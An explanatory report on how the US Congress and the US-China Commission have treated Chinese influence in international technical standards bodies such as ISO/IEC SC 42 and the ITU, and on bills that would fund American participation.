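# The US Congress, the US-China Commission and Chinese influence in technical standards

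## Technical standards, the Commission and why Congress is concerned about China

A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products work together, or lets people test and compare them in the same way. There are standards for the shape of a plug, the radio signal between a phone and a mast, and the checks a company should make on its AI systems. Firms, experts and governments draft and approve them in standards bodies. Most are voluntary consensus standards, which participants develop in an open process and approve by broad agreement. Nobody has to follow them unless a law or contract requires it.

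Since 2020, the US Congress and the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission ("the Commission") have treated the setting of technical standards as a field of competition with China. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to report to it and make recommendations. How much a country can gain through its influence depends on who drafts a standard, who votes on it and who pays.

### One AI standard, from proposal to publication

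The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva, run a joint committee on AI called SC 42. It first met in Beijing in April 2018. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body, serves as its secretariat, and its chair is an American, Wael Diab, whose term runs to the end of 2027, according to ISO. According to the committee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), 49 countries were voting members and 26 were observers. More than 800 experts had produced 40 publications and had 61 projects under way.

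One of those publications is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, risk assessments and internal audits with which an organisation controls the AI it builds or uses. The standard took just over four years to develop. According to a history of SC 42 kept by its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the work began at a meeting in Tokyo in October 2019, where members set up an advisory group on the idea. They approved a study justifying the standard in April 2020 and the project itself that October.

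Under ISO's rules, a simple majority of the participating countries must approve a new project, and at least five of them must actively support it and nominate experts. Those experts write the draft in a working group, where they sit as individuals, not as national delegates. National standards bodies then comment on successive drafts and vote, and Diab notes that each country has one vote. These bodies also consult at home. In Britain, for example, the AI Standards Hub website invited readers to comment on the draft of 42001 by 2 January 2023. For a text to pass, two thirds of the participating countries must vote in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. The last ballot on 42001 ran from 6 October to 1 December 2023, according to the final draft from ISO/IEC (2023), and ISO and IEC published the standard on 18 December.

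Any single government has limited voting power. China and the United States have one vote each, and a text needs 33 votes if all 49 participating countries vote. Consensus does not give large economies a veto. In October 2024 Germany and the United Kingdom objected to a ballot on a template for documenting the ethical implications of an AI application, and Australia and Brazil abstained. The resolutions of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) show that the committee went ahead with the ballot.

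There is more room for influence earlier, when standards are proposed and drafted. In November 2024 the five working groups had conveners from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China. That autumn the committee proposed a new project, *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024). The American committee manager was the formal proposer, and the proposed leader was an expert from the Chinese company Alibaba. The ballot closed in January 2025, and the project has since reached the committee-draft stage, according to ISO's work list. A project leader from Alibaba can shape the outline and first wording, but experts from other countries can rewrite both, and the working group that took on the project had an Irish convener.

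ISO estimates that its central secretariat accounts for only about a fifth of the cost of its standards work. National members' dues and sales of standards cover that share. The organisations that manage projects or lend experts pay the rest, which goes on travel and working hours. Large companies can afford this for years, but small companies and universities often cannot. A government that covers these costs for its experts can send more of them to meetings.

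### A body whose members are governments

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency that issues technical standards, called Recommendations. Campos (2022) explained in *Decision-making and collaboration in ITU-T* that companies can join and help write them, but only member states can vote. Formal votes are very rare, however. Campos, an ITU official, had only recently seen the first in more than 25 years, and added that the agreement of company members still matters for technical texts. ITU approves the great majority of its standards by a fast route that gives companies and governments equal opportunities and takes two months on average. Standards with regulatory implications go through a traditional procedure, where governments' exclusive right to vote matters most.

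Governments also decide what the ITU works on. At its conference in Doha in November 2026, 179 member states agreed on priorities that include AI, according to Gibson (2026) in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* also reports that they agreed to advance AI standards. The member states re-elected an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, as secretary-general with 164 of 173 votes, according to Pham in *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*.

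The contrast with SC 42 is weaker than it looks. ISO's members are national standards bodies. The American one is private, but the Chinese one is a government agency, so a Chinese vote in SC 42 is also a government vote.

### The American and Chinese systems

Private firms lead standards work in the United States. They pay for most of it, and the standards they write tend to be voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, coordinates the federal side but does not direct the companies. A mirror committee, the national counterpart to the international one, develops the American position in SC 42. An older roster on INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and Apple alongside NIST, the State Department and the National Security Agency. It also lists Futurewei, the American research arm of the Chinese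 company Huawei. Federal agencies join much as companies do. In a June 2026 notice, which the contracting site Govly reposted, NIST sought to buy its 2027 memberships in these committees, including the one on AI.

In China the state leads most standards work, and some of the standards are mandatory. *China issues outline to promote standardized national development*, on the Chinese government's Belt and Road Portal, gives the market a larger role, describing a system that will be "market-driven, government-guided" by 2035. The US International Trade Administration also read the outline as a mixture of government guidance and market forces, with subsidies for work on emerging technologies. But the state does choose the fields. *Plan for Promoting the High-Quality Development of the National Standards System*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers the specific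 technologies for which China was creating national standards up to 2025.

*China in International Standards Setting* (2020), by the US-China Business Council, is the most useful account of how the two systems meet. The council represents American companies that do business in China, and its staff interviewed more than 30 members and other participants. They heard that local governments in China pay companies for setting standards, often paying the most for international ones, and that some participants split one proposal into several to collect more. They also heard of government pressure to vote as a bloc. But the council credited Chinese participants with making international standards more comprehensive, and it thought firm procedures could contain the abuses. The interviewees had first-hand experience of the committees, though they also had a commercial interest in the Chinese market.

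### What China has said it wants

China's targets go back at least to 2015, when government plans called for taking part in at least half of all drafting and revision work in recognised international bodies, holding more leadership posts, and becoming a "standards power" by 2020. The target of one half concerns participation rather than control, and by that measure China has little left to gain. According to China Daily, ISO's secretary-general told an audience in Qingdao in July 2025 that about 99% of ISO technical committees include Chinese experts, while China leads around 10%.

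China's leadership role in standards bodies has grown quickly from a low base. The US-China Business Council found that the number of ISO committee secretariats held by China rose 73% between 2011 and 2020, while the American, German and Japanese numbers stayed roughly flat. In 3GPP, the industry partnership that writes the standards for mobile networks, 110 Chinese companies had voting membership in January 2020, compared with 53 American ones. The number of member companies matters more in bodies like 3GPP, where companies vote, than in bodies like ISO, where countries do.

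A project called China Standards 2035 followed in 2018, according to *China's rise as a standards power*, from the Dutch research institute Clingendael. In October 2021 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national outline with goals for 2025 and 2035. One goal, according to CSET's *National Standardization Development Outline*, was to convert more than 85% of international standards into Chinese ones. SESEC's *Outline for National Standardization Development* (2021), a translation from a European office that follows Chinese standards policy, lists two more: more than half of certain publicly important research projects should yield standards, and a national standard should take less than 18 months to develop.

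The 85% goal is evidence against a separate Chinese system, but the Business Council had found that the share of new Chinese standards with international content fell from 35% in 2010 to 24% in 2019. These are compatible, because China can convert nearly every international standard it wants and still write many more of its own.

China's official results for 2021 to 2025 are impressive but a little hard to interpret. SESEC's *Major Outcomes of China's International Standardization During 14th Five-Year Plan* lists 26 new secretariats, 30 more committee chairs and 880 proposals. It also gives two totals for the international standards that China led, 1,079 from the market regulator and 532 from a director at the standards agency, and does not explain the difference. These totals are weak evidence of influence, because one is about twice the other and because a country can lead many minor standards.

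The current five-year plan (2026–2030) continues on both tracks. SESEC's *China Charts 15th Five-Year Plan, Prioritizing Tech, Green Growth, and Opening Up* (2026) reports that analysts at a Chinese state institute found 48 provisions on standards in the plan's March 2026 outline. They include provisions to work on standards for 6G and for pooling computing power, make Chinese and international standards more compatible, and encourage the use of Chinese standards abroad.

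### Standards that nobody votes on

That last provision can apply to de facto standards, which are technologies that become the norm because many people use them, without approval by a standards body. Adobe's PDF file format was a de facto standard for about fifteen years before ISO approved a version of it in 2008.

Infrastructure contracts work in a similar way. Chinese officials count eight foreign railway projects that use Chinese standards. On the line from Jakarta to Bandung in Indonesia, these cover the track gauge, the tunnel cross-section and the signalling. The specifications are formal standards inside China, but they reached Indonesia through a construction deal, and whoever extends or repairs the line will have to take them into account. A law that pays for more American experts to sit in ISO and other standards bodies would not affect standards that spread through construction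 contracts.

### Three concerns, and what each one needs

In Congress, "Chinese influence in standards" covers at least three different worries. They call for different evidence.

The commercial concern is that American companies will lose sales and patent income. A company whose products already fit a new standard avoids the cost of redesign. If the standard cannot be met without using that company's patent, every other manufacturer has to pay for a licence, and in telecommunications the sums can run to billions of dollars. The concern is justified only if the standard depends on patented technology or favours one firm's existing design, and Chinese firms own a growing share of what it requires because of their influence in the committee. If they own that share because of better engineering, American firms still lose money, but the remedy is research rather than diplomacy. The patent concern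 also does not apply to every AI standard. ISO/IEC 42001 covers management procedures, which are unlikely to earn much in royalties, and ISO and IEC had received no notice of any patent needed to use it when the final draft was circulated.

Another concern is that a specification will contain a security weakness, or leave out a protection, so that every product that follows it inherits the flaw. The flaw would have to be in the specification itself, unlike a back door in one manufacturer's equipment, which would be just as dangerous under a perfect standard. Experts from other countries would also have to miss the flaw or fail to persuade the committee to fix it, and manufacturers would have to follow the text as written. These conditions are hard to meet in a committee with hundreds of active experts, but easier to meet in a small working group that few outsiders attend.

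The political worry is that governments will write surveillance or censorship into specifications, such as a face recognition data format with a field for ethnicity, or a network design that makes it easy to cut off one user. Such a function would have to survive the approval process, and buyers or regulators would then have to adopt it. A government that wants to monitor its citizens can buy the equipment whether or not an international standard exists, so the standard matters only if it lowers the price, spreads the function to places where nobody had asked for it, or makes it more respectable. The worry is most plausible in the ITU, where governments hold the votes and can write an approved text directly into national regulation.

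### The Commission, and how a bill becomes a programme

The Commission describes itself on its *Annual Reports* page as a "legislative branch commission". The US Code's section on the *United States-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2020) gives it twelve members. The Republican and Democratic leaders in the House and Senate choose three each, so each party normally fills six seats. Members serve terms of about two years and may serve again. They hold hearings, can ask the Defense Department, the CIA and other agencies for information, and must report to Congress by 1 December each year on the national security implications of trade and economic ties with China.

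The law also lists subjects that each report must cover, from weapons proliferation to food safety. The list does not name technical standards, but it includes technology transfer and China's relations with multilateral organisations. Commissioners whose task is to look for security implications will tend to find them, so their reports are better evidence of what worries Congress than of how standards committees usually behave. The reports must include recommendations for Congress or the president, but neither has to follow them, and the Commission cannot make rules.

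To become law, a recommendation on standards therefore needs a member of Congress to put it into a bill. A committee normally examines the bill first, then the House and the Senate must pass the same text, and the president must sign it, unless two thirds of each chamber override a veto. Congress often passes small measures as part of larger bills, as it did when it created the Commission in a section of the defence authorization act for 2001.

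Even then there may be no money. An authorization permits a programme, but the funds come from an appropriation, which is a separate law. Under the Commission's own statute, for example, whatever sums it might need for 2001 and every year after are "authorized to be appropriated", but this provides no money until Congress also passes an appropriation. Congress could likewise authorize a programme to send American experts to standards meetings without funding it.

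## The Commission's 2020 inquiry and the study of Chinese influence that Congress ordered

The Commission planned a hearing for 13 March 2020 on China's promotion of its own norms and standards. The Capitol grounds closed because of Covid-19, so the Commission took the evidence in writing. On 27 April it held a roundtable, but only for the first panel, whose four witnesses dealt with China's political model. The three witnesses on technical standards never appeared in person. Commissioners sent them written questions, and the answers are in the hearing record, *A 'China Model?'* (2020).

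### What the witnesses disagreed about

Ray Bowen, a senior analyst at the firm Pointe Bello, described a "China Standards" campaign that the Communist Party directs from the top in *Beijing's Promotion of PRC Technical Standards* (Bowen, 2020). He wrote that the Party, the State Council and the Central Military Commission set the strategy, and ministries, state-owned companies and military departments carry it out. Chinese negotiators put standards into diplomatic and trade agreements, and by October 2018 China had signed 45 cooperation documents with the standards organisations of 32 nations. State-owned builders use Chinese specifications abroad and often stay on to maintain what they have built, as on Kenya's railway from Mombasa to Nairobi. Officials also want to merge civilian and military standards so that commercial infrastructure can support the armed forces.

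Bowen drew most of this from Chinese official documents, which are better evidence of the Party's aims than of its results. Many of the testimony's figures come from a 2018 briefing by a Chinese state institute, which counted 67 chairs and vice-chairs in ISO and IEC, 85 secretariats and 425 published standards. The institute had good reason to report success. Bowen also warned that Beijing could cut off countries that depend on Chinese 5G technology. That danger comes mainly from buying Chinese equipment. Ericsson builds to the same 5G standards, and Chinese contributions to them do not give Beijing control over Ericsson's networks.

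Naomi Wilson (2020) gave the view of the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents more than 70 technology companies, in *A 'China Model?'*. Wilson accepted much of the description, writing that government rewards had encouraged irrelevant proposals and the splitting of proposals. In 3GPP, the partnership for mobile standards, participants had complained of large Chinese delegations, crowded agendas and meetings at which a Chinese association coordinated positions. But Wilson added that enforcing the existing rules had eased these problems considerably, and that some working groups had begun to limit each company to one contribution per agenda item.

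Wilson concluded that Chinese participation had "not created undue influence". Wilson said that American and multinational companies were still the most influential in the field and that most accepted contributions to widely adopted standards still came from outside China, but gave no figures. The association's members also had business in China to protect, although they would be among the first to lose money if Chinese companies could rig a standard.

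The sharpest disagreement was over the remedy. Bowen wanted Congress to have NIST catalogue standards and their national origins, warn agencies and companies about them, and limit how ANSI, the private body that represents the United States in ISO, works with foreign organisations. Bowen pointed out that ANSI's president sat on a Chinese government committee of standardisation experts, as did the heads of its British, Canadian, French and German counterparts. Wilson wanted the government to help companies take part, with faster visas for foreign delegates and a yearly meeting of the Americans who hold posts in standards bodies. Both were concerned about standards unique to China, which can force foreign companies to redesign their products, and Wilson saw this as a reason to draw China further into the international bodies.

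The commissioners asked all three witnesses which standards or bodies should worry Congress most. Wilson advised against a short list, because new standards and organisations keep gaining importance, but mentioned several bodies that matter to the industry, including 3GPP and the Internet Engineering Task Force. Bowen named ISO, IEC, the ITU and several national bodies. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations gave the only narrow answer, naming AI standards and SC 42, the committee that writes them. He did not explain why. SC 42 has an American chair and secretariat, so it is not an obvious place to fear Chinese control, but it makes sense to watch it if governments are going to base AI rules on its work.

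### The 2020 annual report

The Commission mostly agreed with Bowen. In *The China Model*, a section of its December 2020 annual report, it told Congress that China treats technical standards as a tool of industrial and foreign policy, and that China's conduct "violates the spirit" of the international bodies. The Commission based these claims on a handful of examples, some stronger than others.

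The Commission cited a 3GPP vote on competing proposals for 5G as evidence that the Chinese government requires Chinese companies to vote as a bloc. Many companies favoured a compromise between a proposal from Huawei and one that the American chip designer Qualcomm preferred. After the first results, the Chinese companies all switched to Huawei's proposal. The founder of Lenovo, which had at first backed Qualcomm, faced public fury in China even after the company changed its vote. The episode shows strong pressure to conform, but public anger is not a government order, and Lenovo's first vote suggests that the company thought it was free to choose.

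The evidence on the volume of proposals is also mixed. Ericsson complained before a meeting in March 2018 that Huawei was flooding the agenda and sending 40 delegates to Ericsson's 25, and the two companies then agreed to cap the number of proposals that a meeting could review. But according to a footnote by the Commission, Huawei made 234 proposals in early 2017, not many more than Ericsson's 214. The Commission judged that cash rewards for proposals were generally "more of a nuisance than a threat". The state-owned company ChemChina, for example, offered about $56,500 for research that contributed to international standards, twice what it paid for work on domestic ones.

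Smart cities are a stronger example. They use networked cameras and sensors to help run the city, and China also uses these systems for surveillance. According to the Commission, ISO and IEC, which work by consensus, turned down Chinese proposals for a working group because the technology was immature. The ITU, where governments have the final vote, set one up in 2015 over American objections, with support from countries that were buying Chinese systems. Between 2017 and 2020, Chinese organisations took part in 246 submissions to the ITU group, compared with 108 for South Korea and 35 for the United States.

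The weakest example is "New IP", an internet design that Huawei and others had taken to the ITU. The Commission relied on a Financial Times report and wrote that the design would give internet providers complete control over every connected device. Its account leaves out Segal's warning to the commissioners that the story was hard to judge without seeing Huawei's submission, and that Milton Mueller, a professor at Georgia Tech, considered the document closer to publicity than to a real standard.

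The Commission also looked beyond the standards bodies, at work that needed no approval from a committee in Geneva. By September 2020, according to Chinese state media, the standards organisation of Guangxi province had set up nearly 5,000 acres of demonstration farms in Vietnam, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, trained 700 people and produced 20 standards.

### The proposed Committee on Technical Standards

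The Commission made 19 recommendations that year and marked ten as the most important. The fourth of these, in the Commission's *2020 Report to Congress* (2020), asked Congress to hold hearings on creating an interagency executive Committee on Technical Standards. Its members would be senior political appointees from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and other agencies with a stake in the subject. The Commission gave the committee six duties:

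- identify the technical standards that matter most for national security and economic competitiveness;
- coordinate the government's work on those standards;
- act as a link between government, universities and the private sector, and strengthen their joint efforts;
- manage contacts with the equivalent agencies of allies and partners;
- set funding priorities and make recommendations to Congress;
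- report to Congress every year on the state of technical standards and their effect on security and competitiveness.

The Commission asked only for hearings, so creating a committee would have required a further decision by Congress or the president. The plan would also have shifted leadership from NIST, which coordinates federal standards work largely through technical staff, to political appointees, who would have decided which standards count as strategic. Wilson had advised against drawing up such a list. But someone has to decide where to send a limited number of federal experts, and a department that sees only its own committees can't easily do that.

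The idea of working through allies has lasted. In January 2025 the Asia Society (2025) urged the Trump administration to form a "Standards Alliance" with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the United Kingdom, led by a senior NIST official with support from the State Department, the Defense Department and the White House science office. Wilson had warned the Commission against a more ambitious version, in which like-minded countries would write their own common standards. Products built to those standards might not work elsewhere, and the arrangement could break competition law. An alliance that only coordinates positions inside ISO or the ITU would avoid most of these problems.

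In another of the ten recommendations, the Commission wanted the State Department to report every year on Chinese conduct in the United Nations and its agencies, including attempts to coerce votes and the behaviour of Chinese nationals in leadership posts. The recommendation did not mention standards, but the reports would have covered the ITU, whose secretary-general at the time was a Chinese official, Zhao Houlin.

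### The study that Congress ordered

A 2020 House bill, H.R. 7139, would have given NIST 180 days to commission a study of Chinese influence from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, according to the text on Bill Sponsor. A similar requirement became law in January 2021 as section 9414 of that year's defence authorization act, but it let NIST choose any suitable organisation. The study was to cover China's policies and coordination among its companies, and to recommend how to respond to them.

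NIST awarded the contract to Makwa Global in June 2021. That November, NIST asked American organisations for their experience of standards work and for ideas on how to limit any undue Chinese influence, with replies due by 6 December. The study was due in January 2023 but came out in August 2022. Makwa Global had worked on it with Exovera, a subsidiary of the defence contractor SOSi. Another part of SOSi had written a report on Chinese smart cities for the Commission in 2020, so the group behind the study was not inclined to play down China's influence.

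Exovera's *A New “Great Game?”* (2022) describes China's influence as strong in the ITU, small but growing in ISO, and hard to measure in both. The analysts reported that most of the experts who take part in standards work believe ISO and IEC rules are robust enough to stop any one country from dominating. They concluded that anxiety about Chinese membership and leadership posts "may be overblown", but that the US government should watch the individual committees and working groups on emerging technologies. They also expected China to keep gaining influence through de facto standards.

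Some of their recommendations would make monitoring easier. They wanted the United States to give standards bodies more money only if those bodies published who wrote each standard and how widely people use it. They also proposed regular audits, which like-minded countries and companies would design together. Other recommendations, including grants and tax incentives for small businesses, dealt with American participation.

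### What the counts can show

Anyone measuring Chinese influence has to rely on what the standards bodies publish, which is very little. According to Exovera, neither ISO nor the ITU publishes a record of votes or discussions with a finished standard. The ITU names a project's editors and supporters while work is under way, then removes the names from the final text. ISO names no authors, so Exovera's analysts had to identify some from press reports and committee web pages. They judged the ISO data too incomplete to analyze trends.

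That leaves counts of posts and members, which give very different impressions depending on the body.

| Measure | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO committees and subcommittees led, 2020 | 64 | 104 | the Commission |
| IEC committees and subcommittees led, 2020 | 11 | 26 | the Commission |
| Companies, universities and other members in the ITU, December 2012 | 16 | 114 | Exovera |
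| Companies, universities and other members in the ITU, July 2022 | 106 | 118 | Exovera |
| Members of the ITU's standards arm, July 2022 | 95 | 83 | Exovera |

China held 64 posts in ISO, equal to about 9% of the roughly 740 committees and subcommittees in which it took part. ISO's secretary-general gave a figure of about 10% in 2025, which suggests a slow rise rather than a takeover, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same committees.

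China's presence in the ITU has grown, but less dramatically than the totals suggest. China gained 49 members in the standards arm between 2019 and July 2022, and 43 of them were universities or associate members, which pay lower fees and have somewhat less autonomy. None of them can vote when governments make decisions. The ITU counts each company under the country where it has its headquarters, so Huawei's American subsidiary Futurewei counts as American.

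Counts of leadership posts need the same care because, as Exovera's analysts noticed, China does best where there is little competition. In the ITU's 2017–2021 working period, a Chinese expert was a rapporteur or associate rapporteur, one of the people who manage the detailed work, on 56 of 81 topics. That share suggests dominance, and the Commission had used similar figures. Each study group has room for five or more vice-chairs, and China has about one in each. There are only 11 chairs, and China held one in the period that began in 2022. Nobody has yet established whether a rapporteur has more influence on a standard than a chair does.

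Counts of proposals are even easier to inflate, because China rewards them. Chinese experts report to the national standards agency how many posts they held, standards they led, votes they cast and meetings they attended. In March 2022 a district of Beijing was offering up to 30,000 yuan, less than $5,000, to any organisation that helped to write an international standard. The ITU approves most of the projects it takes on, so a proposal there has a good chance of becoming a standard, but the standard may go unused. Wilson argued that adoption in the market is the real test, and gave self-driving cars as an example. China had produced many standards for them, yet in 2019 the consultancy KPMG ranked it 20th in readiness for the technology and the United States fourth.

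Even a reliable count of adopted standards would give a minor revision the same weight as a basic design, which can hide a country's influence. Exovera's analysts found that China had often steered the early documents in a field, such as its terminology, roadmap and reference architecture (the general plan of how a system's parts fit together). Later standards build on these, so a country could write a small share of the standards and still have a large effect.

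### Is the influence overstated?

The sceptics' best evidence is that Chinese tactics often fail. Other members reject weak proposals, and working groups change their rules when one company crowds the agenda. China earlier tried to establish its own alternatives to Wi-Fi security and the DVD, but neither was widely adopted. The United States also puts much less effort into the ITU than China does, so a low American count there partly reflects a choice to work elsewhere. Exovera's analysts found that when American delegates decide to oppose something in the ITU, they have been able to find partners and stop it.

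Those who take the threat more seriously reply that good rules do not help if few people are there to use them. Pollock and Taylor, in *Understanding China's Engagement in Technical Standards Bodies*, argue that China's use of leadership posts and procedure at first caught democratic countries "napping". They add that a coordinated response is difficult because some engineers in the industry-led bodies distrust their own governments as well. Clingendael's researchers point to China's policy of developing national and international standards side by side, which means a Chinese delegation can arrive with a finished national text while others are still deciding whether they need a standard. The Commission argued more broadly that the United States should plan for China's ambitions as well as its current abilities.

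The sceptics are right about ISO and IEC as a whole and about the poor quality of the counts, but their critics have a point about parts of the ITU, and probably about some small groups that write the first documents in a new field. Neither side has traced many standards from a Chinese proposal through the final text to the products that use it, so claims about lost American sales are guesswork. When a commissioner asked for a figure, Bowen replied that the loss was difficult to quantify.

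### How export controls kept American companies away

One reduction in American influence came from US export rules rather than Chinese tactics. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply with certain goods and technology without a licence. Giving technical information to a foreign company can count as an export under these rules. Engineers at standards meetings explain their designs to everyone present, which in telecommunications usually included Huawei.

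The department issued guidance that made matters worse. Wilson read it as unintentionally barring American companies from any standards body in their field that also included a listed company. Some companies cut back their participation, which left more of the work to Huawei and other Chinese firms. Wilson did not say how many companies or meetings this affected.

In June 2020 the Commerce Department allowed American companies to share certain technology with Huawei without a licence if they did so to develop or revise a standard. The exemption did not cover other organisations on the Entity List, and in August 2022 Exovera's analysts were still asking the government to clarify export rules that could accidentally discourage American participation. The following month the department extended the exemption to those organisations and to some software.

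## Laws and bills to increase American participation in standards bodies

The CHIPS and Science Act became law in August 2022, the same month Exovera's analysts recommended grants to help small businesses take part in standards work. Section 10245 of the act requires NIST to set up such grants. According to the U.S. Code's *International Standards Development*, the five-year pilot programme serves small businesses, universities and nonprofits based in the United States. They can spend the money on travel, training, dues and other reasonable costs of working in international standards bodies, up to a ceiling that NIST sets.

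The conditions favor experienced applicants over beginners. NIST must consider whether an applicant employs someone full-time with deep expertise in technical standards, and someone who knows the procedures of the body it wants to work in. It must also weigh how the applicant would pay for the rest of the work if the grant fell short. A ten-person company with a good method for testing AI systems but no standards specialist would do badly on these criteria. There is still a case for the criteria, because a newcomer who attends two meetings and drops out will have little effect on a standard that takes four years to write.

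It is unclear whether NIST has ever awarded one of these grants. Section 10245 sets no amount for them and no deadline for starting the pilot. NIST owes Congress its first briefing only after the pilot's second year, so it owes none if the pilot never starts. NIST was also short of money. In March 2024 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, complained in *Warner-Blackburn Bill to Maintain US Leadership in Technical Standards Is Well-Intentioned* that Congress kept adding to NIST's work on new technologies without appropriating extra funds for it.

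### From the Warner-Blackburn bill to the USA Act

ITIF was writing about a newer bill, S. 3849, the Promoting United States Leadership in Standards Act, which Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had introduced in February 2024. It mainly aimed to bring more standards meetings to the United States, where Americans could attend them more cheaply. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it in July 2024 by a unanimous voice vote, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Blackburn Legislation to Reestablish U.S. Leadership in International Technology Standards Passes* (2024). The full Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended in January 2025. U.S. Senate records show that the two senators introduced a new version, S. 1269, on 2 April 2025 and that it went to the same committee.

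In the House, Daniel Webster, a Florida Republican, first proposed a more modest bill, the Utilize Standards for All (USA) Act (H.R. 4906). It would have required NIST to advance principles such as openness and due process in international standards work. The American Institute of Physics's *Utilize Standards for All (USA) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action on the bill after its introduction in August 2025.

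Webster tried again on 15 June 2026 with H.R. 9326, which has the same short title and one co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Utilize Standards for All Act* (2026) combines the principles with the Senate's proposals, often word for word. Both texts even require NIST to issue guidance on reporting the costs described in "subsection (c)(2)(D)", though neither contains that subsection.

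The part on principles would change section 10245 itself. The existing law opens with a "sense of Congress", an opinion with no legal force, in favour of open, consensus-based standards led by industry. H.R. 9326 would turn that opinion into duties for NIST's director. It would also drop the principle of "balance of interests", which means that no single group should dominate a committee. The omission may be an accident, but it is odd because the bill's supporters are worried about Chinese dominance.

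In 2024 Warner's office wrote that organisations backed by the Chinese Communist Party had overtaken the United States "in some key areas", but gave no figures. *Warner, Blackburn Introduce Bill to Reestablish U.S. Leadership in International Standards Setting* (2025) repeats the claim without that qualification, also without figures.

In *Opening Statement of Chairman Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, cited the US-China Business Council for a 58% rise in Chinese-held ISO secretariats between 2011 and 2021, while the American number stayed flat. The council had earlier reported a 73% rise for 2011 to 2020, so the exact increase depends on the count, but either way China started well behind the United States.

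### How the texts differ

The comparison below uses H.R. 9326 as Webster introduced it and the draft of S. 1269 that Blackburn's office posted, the U.S. Senate's *Promoting United States Leadership in Standards Act of 2025* (2025).

| | Section 10245 (law since 2022) | S. 1269 (2025) | H.R. 9326 as introduced (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Travel, training and dues for small businesses, universities and nonprofits | Hosting standards meetings in the United States | Hosting standards meetings in the United States |
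| Briefings to Congress | On the grants, after the pilot's second year | On standards activity within a year; on the grants from the pilot's third year | On standards activity within a year; on the grants from the pilot's third year |
| Web portal | None | Yes | Yes |
| State Department | Not named | Shares or helps with almost every task | Named only in the bill's title |
| Sum authorized | None in the section | $5 million for fiscal years 2024 to 2028 | None |

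For the first briefing, NIST would list the most important AI standards in progress, the bodies working on them and the federal agencies involved. It would also advise on where meetings in the United States would help and how to keep American companies informed. The portal would list international projects and explain how to join them and obtain the texts. It could be more useful to a company that has never heard of SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI, than to one that knows about the committee but cannot afford to attend.

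The sponsors have not settled on a sum. ITIF put the original 2024 authorization at up to $10 million, but by the committee vote Warner's office gave the figure as $5 million over five years. In its 2025 announcement, the office said $10 million over four years, twice the amount in the posted draft. The draft's funding period also starts with fiscal year 2024, which began 18 months before the senators introduced the bill, so they may have copied the clause from the earlier version.

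Under S. 1269, NIST and the State Department would together design a system for agencies to report their standards work, and both would receive the reports. The House bill, H.R. 9326, omits the State Department. NIST would design the system with the White House budget office, and only NIST would receive the reports. It could still consult the State Department but would not have to. The omission matters most for the ITU, where the State Department leads American delegations.

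### What a hosting grant would pay for

Under H.R. 9326 as introduced, a grant could cover no more than half the expected cost of a meeting, and NIST would also set a maximum in dollars. For example, a standards body planning a $400,000 meeting could receive at most $200,000. If NIST set the maximum at $50,000, the body would have to find at least $350,000 itself.

The programme's money goes to whoever hosts a meeting in the United States, so a small American company could not use it to send an engineer to a meeting abroad. The company could still apply for travel money under section 10245, which the bill leaves in place, if NIST had funds available.

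Hosting is therefore an indirect way to raise participation, and it may not be the cheapest. If a week at a meeting in Asia costs $5,000 per person, $200,000 would send 40 Americans. A hosting grant of that size is better value only if it saves Americans more than 40 trips or attracts enough people who would not have flown to a meeting abroad. Neither the senators nor Webster has published evidence on this. The $5 million in S. 1269 would pay for 25 grants of $200,000, or about five a year.

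The text does not require a host to be American, although NIST could add a nationality test in its guidance. To qualify, an organisation must be developing at least one relevant standard that affects a federal agency's interests, or hosting an organisation that is. ISO could apparently qualify, and Chinese delegates could attend the meeting that the grant supported.

H.R. 9326 as introduced does not mention China. It would require federal agencies to report their own participation in standards work, but nobody would have to report on what Chinese companies or officials were doing. The closest provision would require NIST to tell Congress where attendees at subsidised meetings came from. This is hard to reconcile with the announcement of the 2025 version, in which Congressman Daniel Webster's office said it would keep the United States, "not Beijing", in the lead. A neutral text does have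 an advantage, because ISO and similar bodies are open to experts from every member country and might hesitate to take money from an openly anti-Chinese programme. But the bill would give Congress little information about whether Chinese influence was growing.

The bill's timetable is also awkward, because any recommendation to make the programme permanent could be due before the first required briefing on results. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, NIST would have until 30 June to set up the pilot, and any recommendation would be due by 1 January 2029. The first required briefing on results would come in the pilot's third year, which would not begin until the end of June 2029 if NIST used all the time allowed. Even if NIST launched the pilot on the day the bill became law, the third year would begin on the day the recommendation was due. NIST could collect results earlier, but Congress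 would not have seen them in a required briefing. Section 10245 handles this better by requiring NIST to report on results and present any plan for permanence in the same briefing.

### Money and visas

ITIF supported the aims of the 2024 bill but thought its main weakness was the lack of appropriated money. NIST would have to pay for the work from its existing budget or leave it undone. ITIF counted dozens of standards bills in recent years and argued that without funding they make things worse for NIST, because its staff have to do more with less. The objection is stronger against H.R. 9326, which authorizes no particular sum and makes the pilot depend on "the availability of appropriated funds".

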